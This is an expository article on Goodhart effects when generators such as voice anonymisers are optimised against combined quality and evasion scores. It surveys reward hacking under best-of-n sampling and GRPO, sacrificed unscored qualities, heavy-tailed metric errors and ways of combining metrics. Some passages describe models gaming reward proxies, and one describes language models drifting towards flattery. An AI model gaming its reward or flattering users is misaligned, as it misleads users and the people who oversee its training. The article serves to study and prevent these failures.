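# Goodhart effects in generators optimised against combined scores of quality and evasion

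## Generators, combined scores and Goodhart's law

A generator is a system that produces outputs such as text, speech, images or molecules. Its builders usually want several things from the output, and they often combine their measurements of these into a single score so that a training algorithm, a search or a competition can rank outputs. Goodhart's law, an adage from monetary economics, holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. A generator's score can therefore rise while its output gets worse.

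That single number is a composite score, S, and most often it is a weighted sum:

S = w1·m1 + w2·m2 + … + wk·mk

Each m is a component metric, and each weight w sets how much a gain in that metric adds to the total. Some components measure quality, such as the clarity of speech or the sharpness of an image. Others are evasion metrics, which rise when a recogniser (a classifier or detector) fails to identify the output or its source. All of them are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want. A left-out dimension is a property that people care about but no component measures.

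Voice anonymisation is a convenient example because it needs both kinds of component. An anonymiser reproduces the words of a recording in another voice, so that a call centre, for example, can share its calls with an outside analyst without revealing who was speaking. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, sets the rules of a recurring competition for anonymisers. It treats the task as a game between a user who shares speech and an attacker who tries to identify the speaker. The attacker has known recordings of each speaker and a speaker verifier, a program that scores how similar two recordings are. If the score is above some threshold, the attacker concludes that the same person spoke in both.

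A low threshold produces false alarms and a high one produces misses. The equal error rate (EER), as *HLTCOE JHU Submission to the Voice Privacy Challenge 2024* (2024) defines it, is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equally frequent. An EER near 0% means that the attacker almost always tells speakers apart correctly, and 50% is no better than guessing, so a higher EER means more privacy. For the words, a speech-to-text system transcribes the anonymised recording. The word error rate (WER) adds up the substituted, deleted and inserted words and divides by the number of words in the original transcription, a formula that *Listen to the Features* (2026) spells out. Since insertions count, the WER of badly damaged speech can pass 100%. A simple composite score for the anonymiser is then

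S = w1·EER + w2·(1 − WER)

with one evasion metric and one quality metric. Emotion, naturalness and the ability to tell two speakers apart in a meeting are all left-out dimensions of this score.

Real training rewards are similar, except that an EER describes a whole test set and a training algorithm needs a score for each output. In *DDPO-VC*, Wang, Karjadi and colleagues (2026) wanted to hide patients' identities in recorded speech while keeping the signs of dementia that make the recordings medically useful. Their reward is the probability that a dementia classifier gives to the speaker's correct diagnosis, plus a weighted privacy term, which is the distance between the original and anonymised voices according to a speaker verifier. The reward has no term for naturalness, yet naturalness held up. On one of their two test sets, an automatic naturalness rating was 1.73 before this training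 and 1.74 or 1.98 after it, depending on the variant. A dimension left out of the reward does not always decline, and predicting when it will is partly a question for theory.

### How optimisation pressure reaches the generator

Optimisation pressure is how hard a process pushes outputs or model weights towards a higher score. The simplest way to apply it is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the generator unchanged. The generator produces n candidates for the same input, and the user keeps only the one with the highest score. A larger n means more pressure. If candidates' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected score of the kept candidate is n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one candidate, 0.8 for four and 0.99 for ninety-nine.

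Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare choosing the highest-scoring candidate to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to overestimate what the item is worth. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the winner was chosen because of an error in the score. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as the number of candidates, n, grows, so it can improve steadily, decline steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first rose with n and then fell.

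Reinforcement learning samples outputs from the generator, scores them and adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. One common version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a language model on mathematics. For each prompt, the generator produces a group of outputs (64 in that paper). GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each output's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If four anonymised versions of a sentence scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, GRPO would convert those scores to about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. Training would then make the two higher-scoring versions more likely and the other two less likely.

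This calculation uses only the total, not the reward profile, which is the list of an output's component scores before they are combined. With equal weights, a version that scores 0.9 on privacy and 0.3 on words therefore counts the same as one that scores 0.6 on both. *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a speech generator trained through GRPO on three such components: word error rate, similarity to a reference speaker and perceived sound quality. Its developers left out the division by the standard deviation. Training an anonymiser this way would require reversing the sign of the similarity term.

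GRPO usually comes with a KL penalty, a term that grows as the generator drifts from its starting distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the drift, and a coefficient β sets the penalty's weight, which is 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and 0.2 in the dementia work. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO puts the term directly into the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The penalty is meant to keep the generator among outputs for which the score is still a fair guide, and so to prevent reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways that don't serve, or even harm, the goal it stands for.

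But the penalty limits distance, which is only loosely related to harm. *UniGRPO* (2026) compares image-generation training runs with and without a penalty. Without one, the reward on validation prompts rose and then fell, and the pictures took on unnatural, oversaturated textures. A standard KL penalty was strong enough to hold the training reward down markedly, but grid-like artifacts still appeared by step 250. Developers of language models disagree about whether the penalty is worth using. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it is the most common guard against reward hacking, yet the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed it while the Kimi K2 team kept it.

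Designers also apply optimisation pressure when they choose among systems by leaderboard, even without a training algorithm. Entrants in the VoicePrivacy Challenge run the organisers' evaluation scripts themselves, so a team can try several designs and keep whichever scores best. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, set minimum EERs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and ranked the systems that met each minimum by WER and, separately, by how well a classifier could still recognise the speaker's emotion. They considered it an advantage that this scheme gives entrants "clear optimisation criteria". *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) covers the 36 systems that entrants built to those criteria. A leaderboard compares only dozens of systems, far fewer than the many thousands of outputs compared in a training run, but designers understand how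 the metrics work and can change any part of the design.

The 2024 plan also dropped two earlier metrics, one for intonation and one for how distinct different speakers sound, because the organisers' intended applications did not need them. The evaluation that year therefore left out two qualities that some people do need, for instance to follow a meeting with several speakers.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

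Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made the original observation about central banks. In the early 1970s, the banks wanted to control inflation and looked for a variable they could influence that moved with it. Each tended to target the measure of the money supply that had so far shown the most stable relationship with incomes. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984, a reprint of the 1975 paper) examines the British case, which began with a new policy in 1971 and went badly.

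By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. Goodhart grants in a later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the oil shock and a property boom and bust could account for some of this. But the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. This led Goodhart to propose at a conference in Sydney that year that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". By Goodhart's own account, the law was a throwaway line based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis.

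The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the audit of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is easier to remember, but Goodhart's is more exact about what fails, which is the relationship between the measure and what people want once they start to target the measure. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out that training a machine learning model consists of improving a measure, so the measure is the target from the outset.

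*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the relationship between a goal G and a metric M can fail. For a generator, S takes the place of M. Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. If M is G plus a random error, the outputs with the highest M tend to have both a high G and a lucky error, so their true quality falls short of their score. If the goal and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, on average half of any lead in the score reflects a real lead in G. For example, the highest-scoring of a hundred anonymised versions of a sentence tends to owe part of its score to a random error in the speaker verifier's output. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is also the mildest of the four, since quality still rises on average, though by less than the score.

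In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes outputs into a region where the earlier relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. For example, an anonymiser optimised hard enough may produce noise that hides the speaker from verifiers but contains no intelligible words.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a metric in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, retraining the speech-to-text system on anonymised recordings may well lower the word error rate without making the speech any clearer to listeners. Tomashenko and colleagues used a system trained only on unprocessed speech, to make sure that the words come through undistorted.

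Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. Entrants in the 2024 challenge trained the attacker's verifier on their own anonymised speech, so an entrant who trained it badly would report a higher EER, making their anonymisation look stronger than it was. The organisers planned to check for this.

These mechanisms often occur together. When a generator such as an anonymiser is being trained, Goodhart effects are mostly regressional or extremal, because the anonymiser has no stake in the ranking. Causal and adversarial effects tend to come from the people who design, enter and judge the competition.

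### A wrong metric and a missing one

Anyone who has to repair a score needs to know where the relationship broke as well as how. A component metric can itself be wrong, so that it rises while the quality it stands for does not. Or every component can be accurate and the score can still omit something that matters. Suppose that people want K qualities, q1 to qK, that S has metrics for only the first k of them, and that its weights are the right ones. The difference between what people want and what S reports is then

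w1·(q1 − m1) + … + wk·(qk − mk) + w(k+1)·q(k+1) + … + wK·qK

The terms in brackets are errors in the metrics that S contains, and the rest is what S leaves out. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the whole difference the proxy gap and trace it to compressing many qualities into one number. Some definitions of reward hacking cover only part of this gap. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as models exploiting the weaknesses or biases of a reward model to score highly without real improvement. That description fits a flawed metric better than a missing one.

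Thomas and Uminsky describe a case in which both failures arose from one target, for emergency department waiting times in English hospitals in the 2000s. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were, which suggests that the metric was inaccurate. Some hospitals also cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, and even an accurate waiting-time figure would not have measured that harm.

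In *The Content Leash*, Talukder, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published voice anonymiser whose training objective pushed the anonymised voice away from the original, as measured by a speaker verifier, but did nothing to protect the words. They trained two copies from one checkpoint for 3,000 further steps, adding two terms to one copy's objective to keep its sound close to the original and within the original's range. The unprotected copy reached an equal error rate (EER) of 41.60%, near the 50% expected from guessing, but its word error rate (WER) was 117.58% because it had turned the speech into something close to noise. The protected copy had an EER of 21.20% and a WER of 8.29%. The comparison was small, with 50 recordings from ten speakers and a single run. The published system evidently did not behave this way, since its developers reported a WER of 11.9%.

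In another of their runs, the privacy term was at fault. The anonymiser had trained against a small, weak speaker verifier, and by that verifier's measure its voices no longer resembled the originals at all, with a similarity of −0.09 on a scale where 1 is identical. A stronger verifier still matched the recordings to their speakers with an EER of 18.35%. This verifier was a held-out evaluator, meaning it had not been used to train or select the generator, and it exposed the weak privacy metric. Detecting the ruined words, however, would have required measuring the words themselves, because noise defeats good speaker verifiers as well as weak ones.

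Fixing one failure can make the other worse. When Talukder and colleagues replaced the weak verifier with one that imitated the stronger verifier, the EER rose from 18.35% to 39.58%, but the WER also rose, from 8.71% to 39.52%. To make the speech usable again, they had to increase the weight on the term that kept the sound close to the original, which lost part of the privacy gain.

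## Predicting which qualities a score will sacrifice

Talukder and colleagues trained their anonymiser and then measured what it had lost. A designer can predict much of this loss before training by asking what the generator would have to give up to score higher. Economists and AI researchers have built simple models of this trade-off. None describes a real generator in detail, but each rests on a few assumptions that a designer can check.

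### Qualities that compete for limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who cares about L attributes of the world and an AI system that optimises only J of them (J < L). For a generator, the L attributes are the qualities people want from its output. The composite score measures J of these, and the rest are left-out dimensions.

Utility, U, is how much the person values a state of the world. It rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. A cost function, C, rises in the same way, and the system can reach only states whose cost is within a fixed limit. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall. The system changes the state step by step until the score is as high as the limit allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the optimisation method, so their main results do not depend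 on the training algorithm.

Their Theorem 1 is that if optimisation settles in some final state, every attribute left out of the score is at its floor there. For example, an anonymiser could not settle in a state where naturalness, which its score leaves out, was still above the floor. Making the speech slightly less natural would free some resources, since every attribute uses some, and those resources could go towards a small increase in a scored attribute such as privacy. The score would then rise, because it includes privacy but not naturalness. The anonymiser would therefore not yet have reached its highest possible score, so optimisation would not have settled there.

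Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this need not be a bad outcome. People who care little about naturalness, or who can accept it at its floor, may still be better off. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which optimisation is bound to do harm. First, for any chosen level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a compact set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. Second, at least one attribute left out of the score has a low enough floor. When both conditions hold, full optimisation reduces utility to the chosen level or lower, whichever J attributes the score measures.

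To locate the point where the damage begins, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute s:

sensitivity = (∂U/∂s) / (∂C/∂s)

Sensitivity is the utility that a small increase in an attribute adds, divided by the resources the increase takes. Moving resources from an attribute with low sensitivity to one with high sensitivity makes people better off, and the reverse makes them worse off. Optimisation tends to go too far when sensitivity falls as an attribute rises, because people value further improvements less or because those improvements take more resources.

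### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the space available on the page. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers score only revenue and engagement.

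Suppose that every attribute has a floor of 0 and that the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, as they might with a simple chronological feed. The squares add up to exactly 100, so nothing can improve for free. If the two scored attributes rise in step and the two left-out ones fall in step, the system passes through these states:

| Each scored attribute | Each left-out attribute | Score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
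| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

While the score rises throughout, utility climbs from 16 to 20, falls back to 16 by the time the score reaches 14, and ends at 14.14.

Sensitivity explains the turning point. In this example, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start, that is 0.5 for the scored attributes and about 0.07 for the left-out ones, so moving resources towards the score adds much more to the scored attributes than it takes from the others. When all four attributes equal 5, their sensitivities are equal and moving more resources brings no further net gain. By the fifth row, the scored and left-out attributes have swapped their starting sensitivities. The final step has the worst ratio of loss to gain in the table, since the left-out attributes fall from 1 to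 0 while the scored ones rise only from 7 to 7.07.

This suggests scoring the qualities that are currently most sensitive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this raises utility near the starting point if the optimiser wastes nothing, but the designer has to update the score as the sensitivities change.

The outcome also depends on how far an attribute can fall. If none could fall below 4, full optimisation would end with scored attributes of 5.8 and a utility of 19.7, close to the best possible. A designer who cannot measure a quality may still be able to stop it from collapsing, for example by rejecting any output that fails a crude check.

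### How much there is to lose

Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that Theorem 2 is a poor guide to when loss occurs, because it assumes the floors are low enough, and in a given case they may not be. In Neth's example, utility is the sum of two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, each with a floor of 0, subject to the limit 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Optimising a score that measures only happiness leads to x of about 4.25 and y of 0. Utility then falls from 6 to 4.25 for someone who starts with 3 of each attribute, but rises from 4 to 4.25 for someone who starts with 2 of each. Similarly, a generator whose output is already poor has less quality to lose.

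Some left-out attributes are also not worth the resources they would take. In another of Neth's cases, utility is x + 2y, resources are limited to x + y ≤ 5, and the score measures only y. A unit of resources always adds twice as much utility when used for y as for x, so the state with the highest score is also the best one.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit. Many real measures of quality have such a limit, but loss is still possible with them. A listener's rating, for example, cannot go below the bottom of its scale.

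Neth proposes a simpler test, called Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute left out of the score is currently above its minimum, and every reachable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. By Theorem 1, fully optimising the score then leaves things worse than they were at the start. For an anonymiser scored only on privacy, intelligibility would pass this test, because no amount of privacy makes up for speech that nobody can understand. Emotion might fail it if the recordings are only for transcription.

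A failed test does not prove that a score is safe. In the recommendation example, a state with no diversity could still have a utility of 17.3, above the initial 16, and the same is true of well-being. Neither attribute satisfies Actual Balance, yet utility falls below its starting value because both fall to their minimum together. The designer should therefore also consider the effect of losing all the omitted qualities at once.

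Neth distinguishes two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the gap between the best attainable state and the one that optimisation reaches, and it is 5.9 in the recommendation example. Actual proxy loss is the gap between the starting state and the final one, and it is 1.9 in the same example. A score with a large ideal loss can still be worth using if the actual loss is negative and a better score would cost too much to build.

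These results all concern optimisation carried to its limit, and they do not show how soon the harm begins. Experiments suggest that it can begin within the range of real training. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues optimised imperfect proxies in a wide range of reinforcement learning environments and found that performance on the true objective often declined once optimisation passed a critical point, which is the argument for stopping early.

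### Incentives for measured and unmeasured work

An earlier version of this idea comes from the economics of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, argue that employers often pay fixed wages, even when they have good measures of performance, because most jobs contain several tasks and some are hard to measure. If teachers' pay depends on their pupils' test results, for instance, they may neglect creative thinking and writing to teach what the tests cover. In much of the analysis, a worker divides a single pool of attention among tasks, so giving more to one makes it harder to attend to the others.

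In one of their cases, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without any attention to the unmeasured part, the best contract is a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality. This is because a contractor will do some work without a bonus and can divide it as the homeowner prefers, but any bonus would draw all of the contractor's attention to the deadline.

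Like this contractor, a pretrained generator already has many good qualities before anyone rewards it for a particular one. Leaving the generator as it is, or optimising it only lightly, is like paying the contractor a flat fee. If a score omits something essential, this can be better than optimising hard for the qualities that are easy to measure.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, put the theory into a form that allows calculation. In their model each quality depends only on the effort that goes into it, with diminishing returns, and total effort is fixed. People give a quality the weight w, and the evaluation gives it the weight r if it measures that quality at all. A number λ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to what people really want. The distortion index D compares the weight that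 a quality has in practice with the weight that people give it:

D = λ·(r/w) + (1 − λ) for a scored quality

D = 1 − λ for a left-out quality

A quality left out of the score always has the lowest index, because scoring a quality adds a positive term to its index. Wang and Huang use this to prove that an omitted quality never receives more effort than it would in the ideal allocation, and normally receives less.

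Suppose two qualities matter equally, each with w = 1, but the score measures only one of them, with r = 0.8. If λ is 0.5, the index is 0.9 for the scored quality and 0.5 for the left-out one. If each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, effort divides in proportion to the squares of these indices, so the scored quality gets 76% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%. The left-out quality ends up 31% below its ideal level, while the sum of the two is only 4% below. With λ at 0.9, the left-out quality is 83% below its ideal level and the sum is 21% below. A serious loss in one quality can therefore be hard to detect in an overall judgement until the evaluation dominates.

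The calculation also shows that Wang and Huang are wrong to treat 1 as the dividing line below which a scored quality gets too little effort. In this example, a quality with an index of 0.9 gets far too much. The dividing line depends on the indices of the other qualities, and here it is about 0.73.

Designers should therefore rank the indices instead of comparing each one with 1. The ranking depends only on r/w, with the left-out qualities in last place, so it does not require an estimate of λ, which would be hard to obtain. Experts or users can supply the values of w. Designers can find r by computing how the score responds to each quality if the score is differentiable, or otherwise by altering some outputs slightly and scoring them again.

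The ranking can also reveal a problem between two scored qualities. Wang and Huang give the example of raters who struggle to tell an unwelcome but correct answer from a pleasing but wrong one. A reward model trained on their ratings will have a higher r/w for users' satisfaction than for accuracy, and a language model trained with it will tend towards flattery.

### When the predictions weaken or reverse

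Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as a structural result of any finite evaluation. But their proof assumes a fixed budget of effort and separable qualities, meaning that effort on one doesn't affect another. Neither assumption is obviously true of a generator.

A speech generator's architecture and training data limit which combinations of qualities it can achieve. This limit matters more than the generator's computation per second of audio, which is roughly fixed but isn't divided between privacy and naturalness. A generator well short of the limit can improve in several ways at once, which may be why naturalness held up when Wang, Karjadi and colleagues trained their anonymiser to protect privacy and preserve signs of dementia. The anonymiser that Talukder and colleagues trained without protection for the words behaved more as if it were dividing a fixed budget, since its privacy rose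 as the words disappeared.

Even with spare capacity, an optimiser may sacrifice qualities that the score leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a wasteful optimiser, which may drastically lower an unscored attribute for a tiny increase in a scored one. The score does not penalise this, because the unscored attribute has no effect on it.

Separability matters more. The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that lowering an attribute left out of the score always frees resources. But if a speech-to-text system makes fewer errors on natural-sounding speech, naturalness lowers the scored word error rate, and giving up naturalness may free no resources.

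In a variation on the earlier example, let a be a scored attribute and b an unscored one, both with a floor of 0. If the limit is a² + b² ≤ 100, the score is highest when a is 10 and b is 0. If the two attributes help each other, so that the limit becomes a² + b² − ab ≤ 100, the highest possible a is 11.5, which requires b to be 5.8. Optimising for a alone then raises b if it starts at 1. But if both attributes start at 10, which is the best state for people who want the highest sum, b falls to 5.8 and the sum drops from 20 to 17.3. The interaction keeps b from falling to 0 and can even raise it, but optimising for a alone still doesn't produce the highest sum. Wang and Huang likewise expect links between qualities to reduce the distortion without removing it.

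Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar conclusion about pay. When an employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, the best rate of bonus for the measured task is

B1 − B2·(C12/C22)

B1 and B2 are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C12 is how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and C22 is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If B1 and B2 are both 1 and C12/C22 is 0.5, the tasks compete and the best bonus is 0.5. If the ratio is −0.5, effort on either task makes the other easier, and the best bonus is 1.5. By analogy, a designer can optimise more strongly for a score when the qualities it leaves out support the ones it includes.

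An evasion metric can reward a generator for degrading a quality that the combined score leaves out. If intonation helps a speaker verifier to recognise someone, flattening it raises the privacy metric directly. Intonation will then tend to get worse even when resources are plentiful, and so will any other left-out quality that gives the speaker away. The distinctness of voices is a likely example, and the VoicePrivacy Challenge stopped measuring both it and intonation in 2024.

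Before training, a designer can test which qualities a score will sacrifice by making some outputs worse in one quality the score leaves out, then scoring them again. If the score falls, optimisation will tend to preserve that quality, at least up to a point. If the score stays the same, the quality is safe only as long as it does not compete with qualities the score rewards. If the score rises, optimisation will reduce the quality.

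### Errors in the metrics and their tails

So far the component metrics have been accurate, and problems have come only from what they omit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) assumes, as regressional Goodhart does, that a metric M equals the true goal G plus an error. It models optimisation by keeping only the outputs with the highest M, such as the top 1%, and then making the selection increasingly strict.

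The outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error ten times the usual size practically never occurs in a light-tailed distribution such as the normal, but is merely uncommon in a heavy-tailed one such as a power law. An extremely high M may come from an extremely good output or from an extreme error. If extreme errors are much more common than extremely good outputs, the highest scores are almost no evidence of how well an output meets the goal.

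Scores can even be misleading among the outputs that pass. Suppose that the score M is the quality G plus an error, that G lies between 0 and 1, and that the threshold for M is 3. An excellent output needs an error of at least 2 to pass, and a worthless one needs an error of at least 3. When errors follow a power law, those above a higher threshold also exceed it by more on average. If the density is proportional to the error to the power −3.5, the average excess is about 1.3 for the excellent output and 2 for the worthless one. The worse outputs that pass therefore tend to have higher scores than the better ones.

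If the error is independent of the goal, the outputs that pass the threshold are on average at least as good as a random sample, because a better output always needs a smaller error in its favour to pass. For a bounded goal and a power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that as selection becomes stricter, the average value of the goal first rises, then falls sharply, and finally returns to what it was without selection.

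They also derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be in that case. If ρ is the correlation between the metric and the goal, the share of outputs kept should not be much smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). That share is about half for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. In best-of-n sampling, a correlation of 0.99 would justify about seven candidates. The rule is too strict for other cases. When the goal also had a heavy tail, selection in one of their calculations became harmful only at about one in four million. With normally distributed errors, the average value of the goal keeps rising as selection tightens.

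Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and sort the possible outcomes of ever stricter selection into four types:

| Outcome | What happens to the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | It reaches its maximum, and the metric stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, error with a thinner tail |
| Benign | It reaches its maximum, though the metric's correlation with it fades to zero | Normal goal and normal error |
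| Weak | It stays below some level short of its maximum | Bounded goal, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed error that is largest for poor outputs |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang used the word "strong" more loosely, for any case in which the correlation among the top outputs becomes negative.

If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, dependence between them changes only how fast the goal improves as the metric rises. For example, if the goal has a variance of 1 and an independent error has a variance of 0.25, each extra point on the metric yields about 0.8 points of the goal. A covariance of 0.2 between goal and error reduces this to 0.73, and a covariance of −0.2 raises it to 0.94.

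When the error is heavy-tailed, its dependence on the goal can severely reduce the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, worse outputs tend to have larger errors. At high thresholds, raising the threshold tenfold cuts the average goal to about a hundredth if the error's density falls with the power 3, and to about a thousandth if it falls with the power 4. The goal falls faster with the power 4, even though the tail is lighter, because a large error is then a stronger sign of a poor output. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the goal has no minimum and falls without limit, even though the error is zero on average for outputs of every quality.

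Most component metrics have a maximum, which limits how far they can err in the generator's favour, but dependence is still dangerous. Suppose that one in every thousand outputs of an anonymiser is unintelligible noise, and that the speaker verifier fails on this noise and always gives it the highest privacy score. Choosing the best of 10 outputs by that score yields noise about 1% of the time, rising to 63% for the best of 1,000 and more than 99% for the best of 5,000. An average over a small test set would probably miss this. The designer can look for such failures by generating several thousand outputs before training and listening to those with the highest scores.

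### Why covering every quality is not enough

Putting every quality that matters into the score becomes harder as a system gains abilities, because the abilities also have to work together. Wang and Huang count at least one quality for each tool that an AI agent can use and one for each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring at least 55 qualities and 20 tools bring at least 210. Evaluators who doubled their metrics when the number of tools doubled from 10 to 20 would cover roughly half as large a share of the qualities as before.

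A score that covers every attribute people care about can still sacrifice some of them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines scores that rise with every such attribute but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Optimising such a score leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls, but the frontier includes very lopsided states. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible states is bounded, every point on the frontier is the unique maximum of some score that rises with every attribute. In their example, an AI system buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. Even if its score rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, the wrong trade-off can lead it to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

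The recommendation example shows roughly how wrong the weights have to be before optimisation lowers utility. Suppose the score is now a weighted sum of all four attributes. Equal weights give the ideal utility of 20. If one attribute has three times the weight of each of the others, utility ends at 17.3, which is still better than the initial 16. If it has ten times their weight, utility ends at 12.8, which is worse than the 14.14 that resulted from leaving out two attributes.

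Cross and colleagues also consider designers who test a score by comparing it with people's judgements on a sample of possible states. They prove that, in a continuous world, no such test excludes every disastrous score, even if the test allows only small and rare disagreements. Some score will match people's values almost everywhere but have a narrow peak at the worst state. They add that the scores in their proof are not very natural, and that the proof shows only that such scores exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

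Two reward functions are unhackable if raising the expected value of one can never lower the expected value of the other. According to Cross and colleagues, Skalse and others found in 2022 that essentially no such pairs exist for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting of reinforcement learning. A designer therefore cannot expect to find a proxy that is safe under every change in the generator's behaviour, and has to judge how likely the harmful changes are.

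### A checklist before optimising

The designer begins by listing every quality that matters, including those that nobody plans to measure, and then checks each left-out quality against these conditions:

| What to check | Loss is more likely if | Loss is less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Room for improvement | The generator is near its limits, so its qualities compete | It is well short of its limits, so several qualities can improve together |
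| Effect on the score | Making outputs worse in this quality raises the score | Making outputs worse in this quality lowers the score |
| Worst possible level | Users could not accept it | Users could live with it |
| Present level | The quality is good now | The quality is already poor |
| Weights of the scored qualities | They differ widely from what users value | They roughly match what users value |
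| Errors in the metrics | Poor outputs get the largest errors in their favour | Large errors are rare and unrelated to quality |
| Optimisation pressure | Training is long, or the number of candidates is large | Training is short, or the number of candidates is small |

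## Choosing how to combine the metrics

The rule a designer uses to combine the metrics into one number determines which losses on one metric can be made up for by gains on another. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on mathematics problems using three metrics, each running from 0 to 1. Accuracy measures whether the final answer is right, format whether the response follows a required layout, and length whether it stays within a limit. A wrong answer that is short and well laid out has the reward profile [0,1,1]. A right answer that is well laid out but too long has [1,1,0], and a response with no faults has [1,1,1].

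The table applies the main combining rules to these profiles, with a, f and l standing for accuracy, format and length.

| Rule | Formula | [0,1,1] | [1,1,0] | [1,1,1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | (a + f + l)/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | (a·f·l)^(1/3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmonic mean | 3/(1/a + 1/f + 1/l), or 0 if any metric is 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum | the smallest of a, f and l | 0 | 0 | 1 |
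| Product | a·f·l | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gate on accuracy | a·(1 + f + l)/3 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Thresholds on format and length | a, if f and l are both at least 0.9 | 0 | rejected | 1 |

Most people with a problem to solve would prefer an overlong right answer to a tidy wrong one, and only the gate ranks them that way. The equal-weighted sum gives both the same score, which Yuan and colleagues call profile aliasing. Changing the weights replaces this tie with another. If accuracy has twice the weight of each other metric, the overlong right answer scores higher, but the tidy wrong answer, [0,1,1], now ties with [1,0,0], a right answer that is both too long and badly laid out.

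### Sums, means and the minimum

The ordinary average, the two other means and the minimum all belong to one family, the power means:

M(p) = ((m1^p + … + mK^p)/K)^(1/p)

In a power mean, setting the exponent p to 1 gives the average, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0, and the minimum is the limit as p approaches negative infinity. The lower p is, the more the weakest metric counts. *MINT* (2026) uses power means to select training examples for language models, and ranks candidate responses by their worst objective. It presents the minimum as a remedy when a sum lets one objective collapse, but doesn't recommend it in every case.

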